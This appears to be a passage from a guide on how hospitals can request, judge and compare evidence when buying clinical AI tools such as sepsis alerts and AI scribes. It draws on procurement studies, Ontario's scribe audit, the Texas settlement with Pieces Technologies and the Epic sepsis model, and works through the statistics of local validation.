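> Send the results of your latest test of the version you are offering us, on adult inpatients at hospitals that supplied no training data. Name the hospitals or describe their type, and give the start and end dates, the number of patients and the number with sepsis. State how you defined sepsis. Report sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value at the threshold you recommend, with 95% confidence intervals. Report sensitivity separately by age group, sex and ethnic group, and for dialysis patients. State who ran the test, who paid for it and who chose the hospitals. Where you have no result, write "not tested".

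A weak answer would be "Our model achieves an industry-leading AUROC of 0.88 and was rigorously validated on a large, diverse population to minimise bias." The hospital cannot tell where the answer's only number came from, and an AUROC does not show how many alarms staff would face.

A strong answer might describe a test of version 3.2 at two community hospitals from January to December 2025. A university team chose the hospitals and ran the test, and the vendor paid for it. The test included 24,000 patients, of whom 1,200 had sepsis. Sensitivity was 68% (95% confidence interval 65% to 71%), specificity was 90% (89.6% to 90.4%) and positive predictive value was 26% (25% to 28%). The figures here and in the table, which gives part of the breakdown, are invented.

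| Patients | With sepsis | Detected | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 64 | 500 | 365 | 73% (69% to 77%) |
| Aged 65 to 79 | 450 | 306 | 68% (64% to 72%) |
| Aged 80 and over | 250 | 145 | 58% (52% to 64%) |
| On dialysis, any age | 30 | 20 | 67% (49% to 81%) |
| Pregnant | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

This answer is much less flattering than the weak one, but a hospital can use it. The alert misses 42% of sepsis cases in patients aged 80 and over, so a hospital with many such patients might look for another product or lower the threshold for them. The result for dialysis patients looks close to the average, but with only 30 cases the true figure could be below half. The hospital can also estimate the workload, since the alert was wrong for 2,280 patients in a year, or roughly three a day at each hospital.

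Each detail in the request prevents one way of making the result look better than it is. Without the version number, the vendor could send a study of an older model. Without the sites, the test could include hospitals whose data was used to train the model. The dates show whether the test came before a change in practice, such as a new sepsis protocol. The definition of sepsis matters because a model may detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. The number of patients with sepsis is needed because a study can include many patients but still provide little evidence about missed cases.

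The wording has to change for other products. For an AI scribe, the hospital would ask how many notes were checked, who checked them, and how frequent and severe each kind of error was. It could also ask for separate results by language, accent and specialty.

### Which former federal attributes to insist on

The 31 source attributes are a convenient starting point. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* offers a one-page template that covers them, which anyone may adapt. A hospital could make all 31 a condition of purchase, but nine matter much more than the rest and are worth refusing a product over.

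| Attributes | Number | Why they are worth a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| How, where, on whom and by whom the model was externally validated | 4 | A result means little without them |
| Validity and fairness in external data | 2 | They are the best available guide to performance at a new hospital |
| Situations to avoid, and known risks and limitations | 2 | Staff need them to use the tool safely |
| Use of race, sex, age and similar characteristics as inputs | 1 | The hospital needs this for its nondiscrimination duty |

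A condition of purchase works only if the hospital rejects the answer "no information on external validation", which the federal rule accepted. This could exclude a good new product that nobody has tested elsewhere yet. The hospital can avoid this by offering its own data for a test and making the purchase depend on the result.

Six attributes describe how the developer will monitor, update and correct the model. These matter, but at the time of sale they are mostly promises, so it is better to put them in the contract. Another attribute covers studies of patient outcomes. A hospital should always ask for these studies, but so few products have them that requiring them would rule out most of the market. Other attributes, such as who funded the model and the developer's general approach to fairness, are useful background but would rarely change a decision.

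### The case against long forms

Long forms cost vendors money that they could spend on testing. If the vendor in the earlier example spends $2,000 on each of 40 questionnaires a year, the total is $80,000, more than a quarter of the price of the $300,000 validation study. A large company can keep a department for this work, but in a company of 20 people, the engineer who answers the questions may be the one who would have run the test.

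Much of this work is duplication because hospitals ask for similar information in different words. A vendor has to rewrite its answers each time without learning anything new about its product. Even the Council's guide has identical questions on data retention and data ownership in both vendor lists. Most of the 94 questions have two or three parts, so a full reply contains more than 250 answers.

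Shared cards reduce this burden. CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) presents the coalition's card as a first step towards solving "overly complex Health AI procurement". CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page lists 36 organisations, including Kaiser Permanente and Cleveland Clinic, that support a public registry of completed cards. The Radiological Society of North America runs a similar library for imaging.

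Neither library offers much assurance that a card is accurate. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards* describes a process for flagging incomplete cards, and RSNA checks that a card has the right format and working links. A card with a misleading sensitivity figure can pass both checks. Cards also go out of date. CHAI recommends that developers issue a new one when the directions for use change or a new risk emerges, so the buyer should check that the card describes the version on offer.

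Another objection is that nobody at the hospital may read the answers properly. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support for this, drawing on interviews with 55 people from hospitals and companies in four European countries. Even people directly involved in buying AI often found the process opaque and hard to reconstruct. Responsibility was split between departments, and hospitals sometimes left clinicians out to protect their time, so an answer about sensitivity in older patients could easily go to someone who cannot judge it. However, the study did not measure whether anyone read vendors' forms. Its formal analysis used interviews from only one German site, which the other teams compared with their own.

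Long forms are still useful in some cases. A hospital that asks about subcontractors may learn that an AI scribe sends recordings to a language-model company without an agreement to protect patient data. The Council recommends its full assessment for products that could threaten a patient's life. It advises small and rural hospitals to concentrate on a basic set of questions, but its appendix does not mark which questions are basic.

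A small hospital therefore has to choose for itself. It can ask, for each question on the list, who will read the answer and which answer would stop the purchase. It would probably drop the question about how a vendor inventories the AI tools in its own offices. The request for a hazard analysis should stay, provided a clinician has time to read the analysis.

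## Judging vendors' answers and spotting checkbox compliance

Asking for evidence changes what a vendor tests only if hospitals can tell a real answer from an empty one. In the earlier worked example, the study became the vendor's better choice only once about two in three of the buyers who required evidence rejected an unsupported assurance. Most empty answers are checkbox compliance, in which the vendor completes the box or supplies a certificate without the testing or risk reduction that the buyer wanted. Such answers are often true, which makes them awkward to reject.

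The most detailed study of what vendors write when a buyer asks about their AI comes from American local government, so some of it applies only loosely to hospitals.

### What vendors wrote on 39 government forms

US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023. It publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about topics such as a system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. More than 300 public bodies use the form. The coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms, and vendors generally have to fill one in before joining the coalition or selling to its members. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that the answers are complete.

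*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, analysed the 39 forms that the coalition held in October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific detail), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

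Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. Only the lowest score went to 22 forms for their answers about training data. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images", and another that its data were "collected with proprietary methods". Ten more forms got the middle score, typically for naming a type of data, such as old permit files from city departments, but they rarely said which cities had supplied it. A hospital would have the same difficulty if a vendor said only that its model was trained on "inpatient records", because it wouldn't know which hospitals the records came from.

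Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure. For example, a vendor might name word error rate, a measure of how often transcription software gets words wrong, without giving its own rate. No form got the top score for performance. The maker of a chatbot for government staff gave one of the more useful answers, reporting a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90%. The answer scored only 2 because the vendor did not explain how it had run the test. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so buyers could not compare two products on the same material.

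Like the counts of FDA summaries, the scores measure what vendors disclosed, not what they tested. The researchers also had to decide which of the form's questions matched each part of the rubric, and others might have matched them differently. These vendors had chosen to take part in a coalition for responsible AI, so vendors in general may well disclose less.

### Why the answers were thin

Vendors told the researchers that anything they sent to a government could become public. One complained that "everything's FOIAed", because competitors could get the form under freedom of information law. Another would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without lawyers worried most about the legal risk. Some vendors could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and did not know what data it was trained on.

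Many vendors also treated the form as advertising, which is understandable when the registry works as a marketplace. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some buyers encouraged this, including a finance specialist at a city agency who wanted to know how the AI solved the problem but had no interest in how it worked.

These reasons explain the missing information about training data better than the missing test results. A company can publish its error rate without revealing its prompts, and it can test its own product without knowing anything about GPT-4's training data. Legal risk is a stronger reason for withholding results, since a published figure may turn out to be wrong, but a vendor can reduce that risk by describing how it got the figure.

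Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms work better as the start of a dialogue than as a basis for judging quality. A privacy specialist at one agency described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use it as a "gotcha". Buyers can follow up on even a weak answer. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the software. The researchers advise the coalition not to award its quality certification on the forms alone, and they expect governments to need audits, pilots or tests as well.

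The interviews support this view, but the researchers did not measure whether dialogue led to better evidence. Dialogue also takes staff time, which a small hospital would notice, and a helpful sales team can leave a good impression without providing any new results. If a call is enough to satisfy customers, the vendor has no more reason to pay for a study than if a written paragraph were enough. The hospital can limit this problem by having the vendor put its corrected answers in writing and by deciding beforehand which gaps would end the purchase.

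### How far this applies to hospitals

Like cities, hospitals send vendors open-ended questions, often without the expertise to judge the replies, and many of their vendors build on other companies' models. These parts of the study should therefore apply to hospitals. Vendors may worry less about publicity, because a hospital can sign a confidentiality agreement and need not post the answers, although public hospitals may be subject to public-records law. A vendor whose product is a medical device has usually had to prepare test reports for a regulator, so hospitals can expect fuller answers than cities get, at least for devices.

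Scribes are a harder case, and a recent Canadian audit covers them directly. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 scribes for health-care providers to buy. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the agency relied mainly on vendors' own declarations that they met the security and privacy requirements. Vendors had to describe their processes for handling bias but did not have to send test results. *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026), an article by doctors in Healthy Debate, calls the reliance on unverified information from vendors the most significant finding, though most headlines were about the scribes' errors.

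Supply Ontario tested accuracy once, by giving every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations and having medical professionals check the resulting notes. All 20 approved products made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. Even this small test revealed faults that the vendors' declarations had not. The products' real performance may be worse, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises and only had to sign a statement that they had not edited them.

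### The Pieces case

Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies, which makes the record-summarising software mentioned earlier, shows how hard it can be to judge even a precise answer. When it announced its first million summaries, Pieces Technologies (2023) reported a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% and said it guaranteed its low rate by contract. Its chief executive expected to get below one error per million summaries.

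The severe error rate that Texas later disputed, less than one in 100,000, was a hundred times lower. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same limit written as a percentage. A hospital would have needed the company's definitions to know how a critical error differed from a severe one, and why both had the same limit.

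At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024). The attorney general said that Pieces' figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety, but did not give a corrected rate. In its more cautious legal allegation, the state said that the claims "may have violated" its law on deceptive trade practices, as the law firm Kelley Drye notes in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

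Pieces stood by its rate. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal, reported in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it accused the attorney general of misrepresenting the agreement. Pieces said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucinations and did not mention safety. It added that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in inpatient summaries. This is a fair point, but without a common definition of "severe", hospitals could not interpret the advertised rate unless Pieces explained its own definition.

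The agreement lasts five years, carries no financial penalty and, according to Pieces, could end after one year at its request. Besides having to explain its measures or get an auditor to support them, Pieces must:

- avoid unsubstantiated claims about its products' accuracy, testing and monitoring;
- disclose any financial arrangements with people who endorse its products;
- tell customers what types of data and models it used, and what the products are for;
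- disclose known or reasonably knowable risks, limitations and misuses;
- give users the documentation they need to watch for patterns of inaccuracy.

Kelley Drye suggests that buyers turn terms like these into questions for other generative AI vendors. A hospital could easily add them to its questionnaire.

### How many notes would support the claim

Suppose the advertised rate means severe errors per summary, and that reviewers catch every such error. If the true rate is p, the probability that a random sample of n summaries contains no severe errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a small p, this is very close to e^(−np). To support a rate below p with 95% confidence, the sample has to be large enough that a clean result would occur only 5% of the time if the rate were as high as p:

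e^(−np) = 0.05

np ≈ 3

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in 100,000, n is about 300,000.

| Rate the vendor wants to rule out | Summaries to review, with no severe error found | Pieces' use of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Advertised in August 2023 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Disputed by Texas in 2024 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | The chief executive's target |

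At five minutes each, 300,000 reviews would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 people working full time for a year. If the reviewers found one severe error, they would need about 474,000 reviews to support the same claim. If they noticed only 80% of severe errors, they would need 375,000 reviews even if they found none.

Pieces had enough summaries for such a review. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million, so 300,000 would have been less than 6% of them. A buyer needs to know how many of the summaries someone had compared with the patient's record. In the 2023 announcement, a chief medical officer at one of Pieces' customers cited the low percentage of the summaries' content that clinicians had edited. As with scribes, few edits are weak evidence of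 accuracy. The arithmetic shows how much checking it would take to support the advertised rate, but it does not show that the rate was wrong.

Individual hospitals cannot do this much checking. In the scribe pilot described earlier, physicians checked 356 notes. Even if a sample of that size contained no severe errors, it would support only the claim that fewer than about one in 119 notes has a severe error.

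A hospital can cast doubt on an extreme claim with much less work. If the true rate were one in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 summaries would contain a severe error only about 1% of the time. A hospital that finds one therefore has good reason to go back to the vendor, if it used the vendor's definition of "severe".

### Signs of checkbox compliance

A performance figure without a dataset is easy to recognise. On one FactSheet, a vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The buyer could not know how many questions the test had, how hard they were, or whether the developer had used them to improve the product. A request as specific as the earlier one for a sepsis alert would have ruled out this answer. Pieces' rate had a similar weakness, since a hospital needed to know how many summaries reviewers had checked.

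Certificates cause more confusion because they are real evidence, but of how a company is run rather than how well its product works. A SOC 2 report contains an outside auditor's findings on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A hospital should want both from a company that handles its patients' data, but an AI scribe from a certified company can still write down the wrong drug. ISO 42001, a newer standard, covers how a company manages AI, not how accurate a particular model is. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often relied on security certificates as a rough guide to a vendor's practices, and that nothing comparable existed for bias or model behaviour.

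Even a security certificate helps only if someone reads it. The Auditor General of Ontario found that 11 of the 20 approved scribe vendors had sent no SOC report or equivalent certificate, although all 20 had declared that they kept the necessary documents. When vendors sent a SOC 2 report, evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether its auditor had noted exceptions, but not whether it covered the controls they would expect for AI risks.

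Vendors may also answer a question about performance by citing the time their product saves. One FactSheet reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", and Pieces advertised savings of 30 minutes to two hours per user per shift. Hospitals have good reasons to care about time savings, but these are not evidence of accuracy. A scribe can save time even if it leaves out much of the consultation, and clinicians save more time if they stop checking the notes.

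Some answers would fit almost any product, such as one vendor's statement that it had trained its models on "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet". If a vendor sells several products, the hospital can compare its answers about two of them. Identical text about training data, bias or limitations suggests that nobody wrote it with either product in mind, though identical text about passwords or data storage is normal because the same staff may run both systems.

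An answer that lists no failures is also suspicious. FactSheet answers about performance rarely mentioned tests that could have revealed limitations or harms. All 20 scribes tested in Ontario made errors, even though the test used just two recordings, so a scribe vendor that reports no known failures has probably not looked for them or has decided not to disclose them. A hospital can ask which errors reported by customers in the past year were the most serious and what the vendor changed as a result.

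None of these signs proves that a product is unsafe. A small company with a good product may show several of them because a salesperson filled in the form. The hospital can reasonably send one specific follow-up request with a deadline, such as "send the test report behind the 90% figure". If the vendor replies with more prose instead of the report, the hospital can treat the product as untested. A hospital that checks for these signs can still be fooled by a vendor that invents a detailed, plausible report, which is one reason for hospitals to run their own tests.

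### Fairness figures that improve while more people are missed

A table of results by patient group is much better than a paragraph about fairness, but a vendor can improve one column of it without helping anyone. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulation with student records from a public college in Ontario. The college used software to predict which new students would complete their programmes, so that advisers could contact the others. Because the researchers could not experiment on the college's own system, they built a replica and tried six ways of making its predictions fairer. They changed only its outputs, as a customer without access to the model would have to.

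The clearest failure was an adjustment that nearly closed a gap between men and women by predicting success for nearly everyone. Among students who went on to succeed, the share whose success the replica correctly predicted rose from 96.6% to 99.8% for women and from 93.1% to 99.5% for men. But the share of struggling students whom the software missed also rose, from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. In a different test, the researchers narrowed a gap between domestic and international students, but the software then missed more of the domestic students who were struggling.

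McConvey and colleagues do not expect the replica's exact numbers to hold for any real vendor's system, but the same underlying problem could arise in a hospital. Suppose a sepsis alert has lower specificity for older patients than for younger ones. The vendor could shrink that gap by raising the alarm threshold for everyone, which would reduce false alarms but miss more sepsis in both groups. A hospital that saw only specificity would conclude that the alert had become fairer. Hospitals therefore need sensitivity and specificity for each group, before and after any adjustment, along with the number of patients the alert missed.

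### Whether thin disclosure is better than none

One argument for accepting thin answers is that a written claim can have legal consequences later. The Pieces case partly supports this. The company had advertised a number, which gave the attorney general a specific statement to investigate, and the settlement requires Pieces to tell its customers more. Vendors in the FactSheet study also limited what they wrote because of the legal risk.

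That caution is also the argument's main weakness. A claim of less than one error in 100,000 can be false, but it is hard to say what would make "revolutionize government operations" false. American courts often treat such vague praise as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable buyer would rely on. The more a vendor fears enforcement, the more reason it has to write vaguely. Most of the thin answers on the FactSheets would therefore help little in a dispute, and the 21 forms without performance results contained no figure to enforce.

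The earlier sepsis request makes this harder for the vendor by requiring either a number or the words "not tested". Claims are also worth more when they are easy to check. If a vendor writes that it validated its model at three named hospitals, the buyer can call them. If it claims an extremely low error rate, the buyer may need thousands of reviewed notes to check it.

Enforcement also comes late. Texas acted after at least four hospitals had already started using Pieces' software on their patients. Before signing, any of those hospitals could have asked how many summaries reviewers had checked and how many severe errors the reviewers had found.

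## Comparing products in a tender and testing them locally

Vendors' written answers are hard to compare because each vendor chooses its own test, patients and measures. In a tender, several vendors bid against one specification and a panel scores the bids. The answers then share a format, but the evidence behind them becomes comparable only if their products must also go through the same test.

### How English hospitals bought AI for chest scans

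In July 2023 the NHS in England launched a £21 million fund to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 of its 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. The trusts bought through 12 regional imaging networks, and every trust in a network had to use the tool its network chose. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed ten of these networks between March and September 2024 for *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. They interviewed 51 people from networks, trusts and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents, including the scoring summaries.

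Before bidding, suppliers had to get onto a national framework, a list of pre-approved firms. They had to show that they complied with medical device and data protection rules and held a basic cybersecurity certificate. These checks removed unlawful products but could not show which tool found more cancers.

The networks then received between four and nine bids each, with an average of 6.6. The panels included radiologists, radiographers, chest doctors and IT specialists. Members scored the bids separately on criteria such as clinical effectiveness, cost and social impact, then met to agree on a joint score.

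Several panel members said the documents did not help them make an informed choice. Suppliers sent so much material, some of it highly technical, that members could easily miss key details. Some members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers had also done little to adapt their bids, and some sent diagrams that did not match the IT systems described in the specification. A few networks had members read only the parts in their own field, which saved time but left fewer people to question each claim. Panel members suggested that seeing the tools work on local imaging systems would have helped.

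Every network had to consider equity, but doing so generally did not change the result, and some interviewees called it "box-ticking". Buyers, like vendors, can therefore end up treating requirements as a formality.

Only two of the 16 suppliers that bid won contracts in the ten networks. Most of the winning tools had scored highest on quality, so those two suppliers may have had the best products. But the networks also shared specifications and example questions, which could have led them to choose the same suppliers. All ten networks heard from losing suppliers. Some wanted feedback to strengthen future bids, while others alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The requests for feedback suggest that a tender can influence what suppliers prepare next, but Ramsay and colleagues did not examine whether any supplier later ran a new study.

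The programme expected contracts by November 2023 and the first clinical use a month later. In the three networks the researchers studied most closely, the contracts came in March, May and September 2024. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the tools. Disputes with losing suppliers caused some of the delay. Trusts also had their own contracting rules, safety approvals and IT systems, so staff often had to repeat work at each one.

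Project teams tested the tools on old scans and ran them in "shadow mode" before clinical use, but they did this only while preparing for deployment, after the network had chosen its supplier. A poor result could still delay the launch or lead to changes, but it came too late to help the panel choose between six or seven bids.

### What a procurement framework could require

A procurement framework could require more than legal compliance. In *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation*, Evans, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop with vendors, procurement staff, clinicians and regulatory specialists. They say that about £25 billion of the £30 billion the NHS spends each year on outside products and services goes through frameworks. A vendor that cannot get onto the right framework may therefore lose access to much of the market, so a framework requirement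 would give it a far stronger reason to run a study than one hospital's request would.

Participants suggested that frameworks specify performance indicators that set out the type and scale of benefit a contract should deliver. Frameworks could also hold each vendor's model card, clinical evidence and data protection documents, so hospitals would not have to request them separately. At present, buyers often change the national forms to suit their own attitude to risk. They keep the changes to themselves because they fear being seen to differ from other hospitals, so vendors receive many slightly different requests.

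Holding documents centrally would save work, but it would produce new evidence only if the framework refused vendors that lacked a study. It would also not solve the problem of secrecy. Vendors told buyers that some information was commercially sensitive, and buyers sometimes took this as evasion.

Strict entry rules could be hard on small firms, which Evans and colleagues say make up most AI vendors. Some frameworks accept applications only at the start and then run for several years, so a company with a good new product could have to wait years to apply. A framework that stays open to applications avoids this but can cost more to run. These are the views of workshop participants, and the paper does not test whether tougher entry rules change what vendors do.

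### How Ontario weighted accuracy

Giving every vendor the same test has little effect if the test contributes little to the final score. Supply Ontario gave all its scribe vendors the same two recordings, but the resulting notes were worth only 20 of the 530 points. The Auditor General of Ontario published the maximum scores and the averages for the 20 approved vendors. The table groups the smaller items under their main headings.

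| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security controls, including outside audits | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note formats, languages and multiple speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
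| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |

A vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any criterion. It could score zero for accuracy, security and bias and still reach 407, so the accuracy of its notes could almost never decide the result. A vendor's location could decide it, because a vendor with no points for its presence in Ontario could reach 371 only with full marks on everything else.

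This is hard to reconcile with how OntarioMD, which helped to design the process, had presented the list. OntarioMD's chief medical officer called it "a curated selection built around real-world clinical needs" in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025) and said that primary care physicians had helped to develop every criterion, including documentation accuracy. The physicians may well have helped to design a sensible accuracy test, but it carried very little weight.

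Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy, bias and security more points. It argued that its mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave them enough weight. This is a weak defence, because vendors met the mandatory requirements by attesting that they complied. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, which may matter more than the weights. With a minimum score for accuracy, a vendor couldn't make up for inaccurate notes with points for a local office and a good training programme.

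### Giving every vendor the same test

McLeod Health, a non-profit group of seven hospitals in North and South Carolina, ran a more demanding comparison of scribes in 2024. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, Collier and colleagues, 2026) describes how McLeod wrote scripts for 15 consultations, five each in family medicine, cardiology and general surgery. The scripts included strong accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. Staff played the patients, and three of McLeod's physicians conducted the consultations.

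Three vendors sat in the front row, recorded the consultations as they happened and handed over their notes immediately, with no chance to edit them. The immediate handover closed a gap in Ontario's test, where vendors produced their notes on their own premises. A fourth vendor worked from recordings. McLeod then removed the vendors' names and had 25 evaluators rank the notes. The fourth vendor dropped out over its price and contract terms. The other three received 57, 44 and 25 points.

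McLeod invited the vendor with the best notes and the runner-up to demonstrate their scribes inside its Epic record system. About 90% of the nearly 20 physicians who saw both demonstrations preferred the runner-up. Technical reviewers agreed, citing extra functions such as chart summaries, voice commands and help with billing. McLeod cancelled a planned side-by-side trial and bought the runner-up's product.

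That may have been a reasonable choice, since doctors won't use a scribe they find awkward. But the evaluators had ranked vendors by overall note quality without counting errors, so McLeod could not tell whether the winner's notes left out fewer drugs or were merely better written. The later pilot measured time, revenue and satisfaction, and its only measure of accuracy was a median rating of 7.5 in a survey that 18 physicians answered. Vendors could reasonably conclude from this purchase that adding features would win them more business than reducing errors.

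A hospital in Perth, Australia, compared six radiotherapy contouring products, which outline tumours and healthy organs on a scan so that staff can aim the radiation. Rusanov, Ebert and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy*, scored each product from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. Performance, data security and price each counted for 20% of the total. Integration with existing systems and the range of scans and patients covered each counted for 15%, and transparency and support tools for 5% each.

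| Vendor | Performance score | Weighted total | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 3.83 | 1 |
| F | 4.5 | 3.30 | 2 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.83 | 3 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.73 | 4 |
| D | 3.5 | 2.43 | 5 |
| E | 3.5 | 2.05 | 6 |

Performance counted for five times as much here as accuracy did in Ontario, and the two best performers came first. But vendor C, which had the lowest possible performance score, ranked above two vendors that scored 3.5, mostly because it did better on data security. A minimum performance score of 2 would have excluded it. The researchers assigned all these scores retrospectively, using criteria they developed partly from their experience with the products, so the table does not show how the hospital originally chose.

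The comparison also showed what vendors had left out. Only vendor A warned that its software might do worse on patients with an unusual posture or a prosthesis. Most vendors gave little information about where they kept patient data or who owned it.

Even when every product processes the same scans, the choice of measure affects the result. The most common measure of contouring, the Dice coefficient, runs from 0 for no overlap with an expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match. Rusanov and colleagues warn that it correlates poorly with the time staff need to correct an outline. They recommend measures that compare the edges of the outlines, and suggest having at least three experts agree on the reference outline, because experts' outlines also differ.

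### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

The best-known case for local testing is the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on patients at their own hospital, where its AUROC was 0.63.

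The test covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays, or about 6,900.

Much of the disagreement was about what to count as success. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had built the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, so the model got no credit for finding sepsis that doctors were already treating.

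Epic defended its model by pointing out that hospitals can choose a threshold that suits them. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's estimate that, in live use, the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This is a real benefit, since sepsis kills quickly. But that is one such patient for about every 38 stays with an alert, and the benefit depends on staff continuing to respond to the alerts. According to STAT, there were so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

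Epic then replaced the model. It adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, STAT). Both changes addressed weaknesses that the Michigan test had exposed. But Epic told Becker's that it had started work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, so the paper did not start the redesign, though it may have influenced it.

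Training a model on a hospital's own data should make it fit that hospital's patients better, but it also makes published studies less useful. Each hospital ends up with a slightly different model that nobody has tested elsewhere, so the hospital has to run its own test or go without one.

That test has to check when the alerts arrive as well as how many are correct. Researchers quoted in University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suspect that some of the data Epic's model uses reflect clinicians' own suspicions. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood test, and a model that uses that order will then raise the patient's risk score. The prediction may be correct, but the doctor already suspected sepsis. A hospital can check for this by counting only the alerts that came before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis.

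### How prevalence changes the value of an alert

As earlier examples showed, positive predictive value (PPV) falls when a condition is rarer. For a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the PPV at prevalence q, the share of patients who have the condition, is:

PPV = (0.8 × q) ÷ (0.8 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q))

The first term in the denominator is the share of all patients who trigger a correct alert, and the second is the share who trigger a false one. The table applies the formula to 1,000 patients.

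| Prevalence | Patients with the condition | Correct alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

At 20% prevalence, two in three alerts are correct. At 5%, seven in ten are false.

Panels can easily misjudge bids if they compare PPVs measured at different prevalences. Suppose one vendor reports a PPV of 67% from intensive care units with a prevalence of 20%, and another reports 40% from general wards with a prevalence of 5%. On those wards, the first product's PPV would fall to 30%, below the second's. The panel should therefore ask for sensitivity and specificity and work out the PPV at its own hospital's prevalence. The result is only an estimate, because sensitivity and specificity can also change if patients in one place are sicker or doctors record different information about them.

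### How many patients a local test needs

A hospital that wants to estimate sensitivity needs enough patients who actually have the condition. If it expects a sensitivity of p and wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d, the number of cases is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

With an expected sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points:

n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246

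At 5% prevalence, the hospital needs about 4,900 patients to find 246 cases.

| Margin of error | Cases needed | Patients needed at 20% prevalence | Patients needed at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 310 | 1,240 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 1,230 | 4,920 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 3,415 | 13,660 |

A small hospital with 1,200 admissions a year would see about 60 cases in that time if 5% of patients had the condition. After a year, it would know only that the tool's sensitivity was probably between 70% and 90%. It would need about four years to narrow the margin of error to 5 points either way, and by then the vendor might have replaced the model. Using old records would avoid the wait, but someone would still have to establish which patients had the condition. At ten minutes a record, reviewing the 4,920 records needed for the 5-point margin would take 820 hours.

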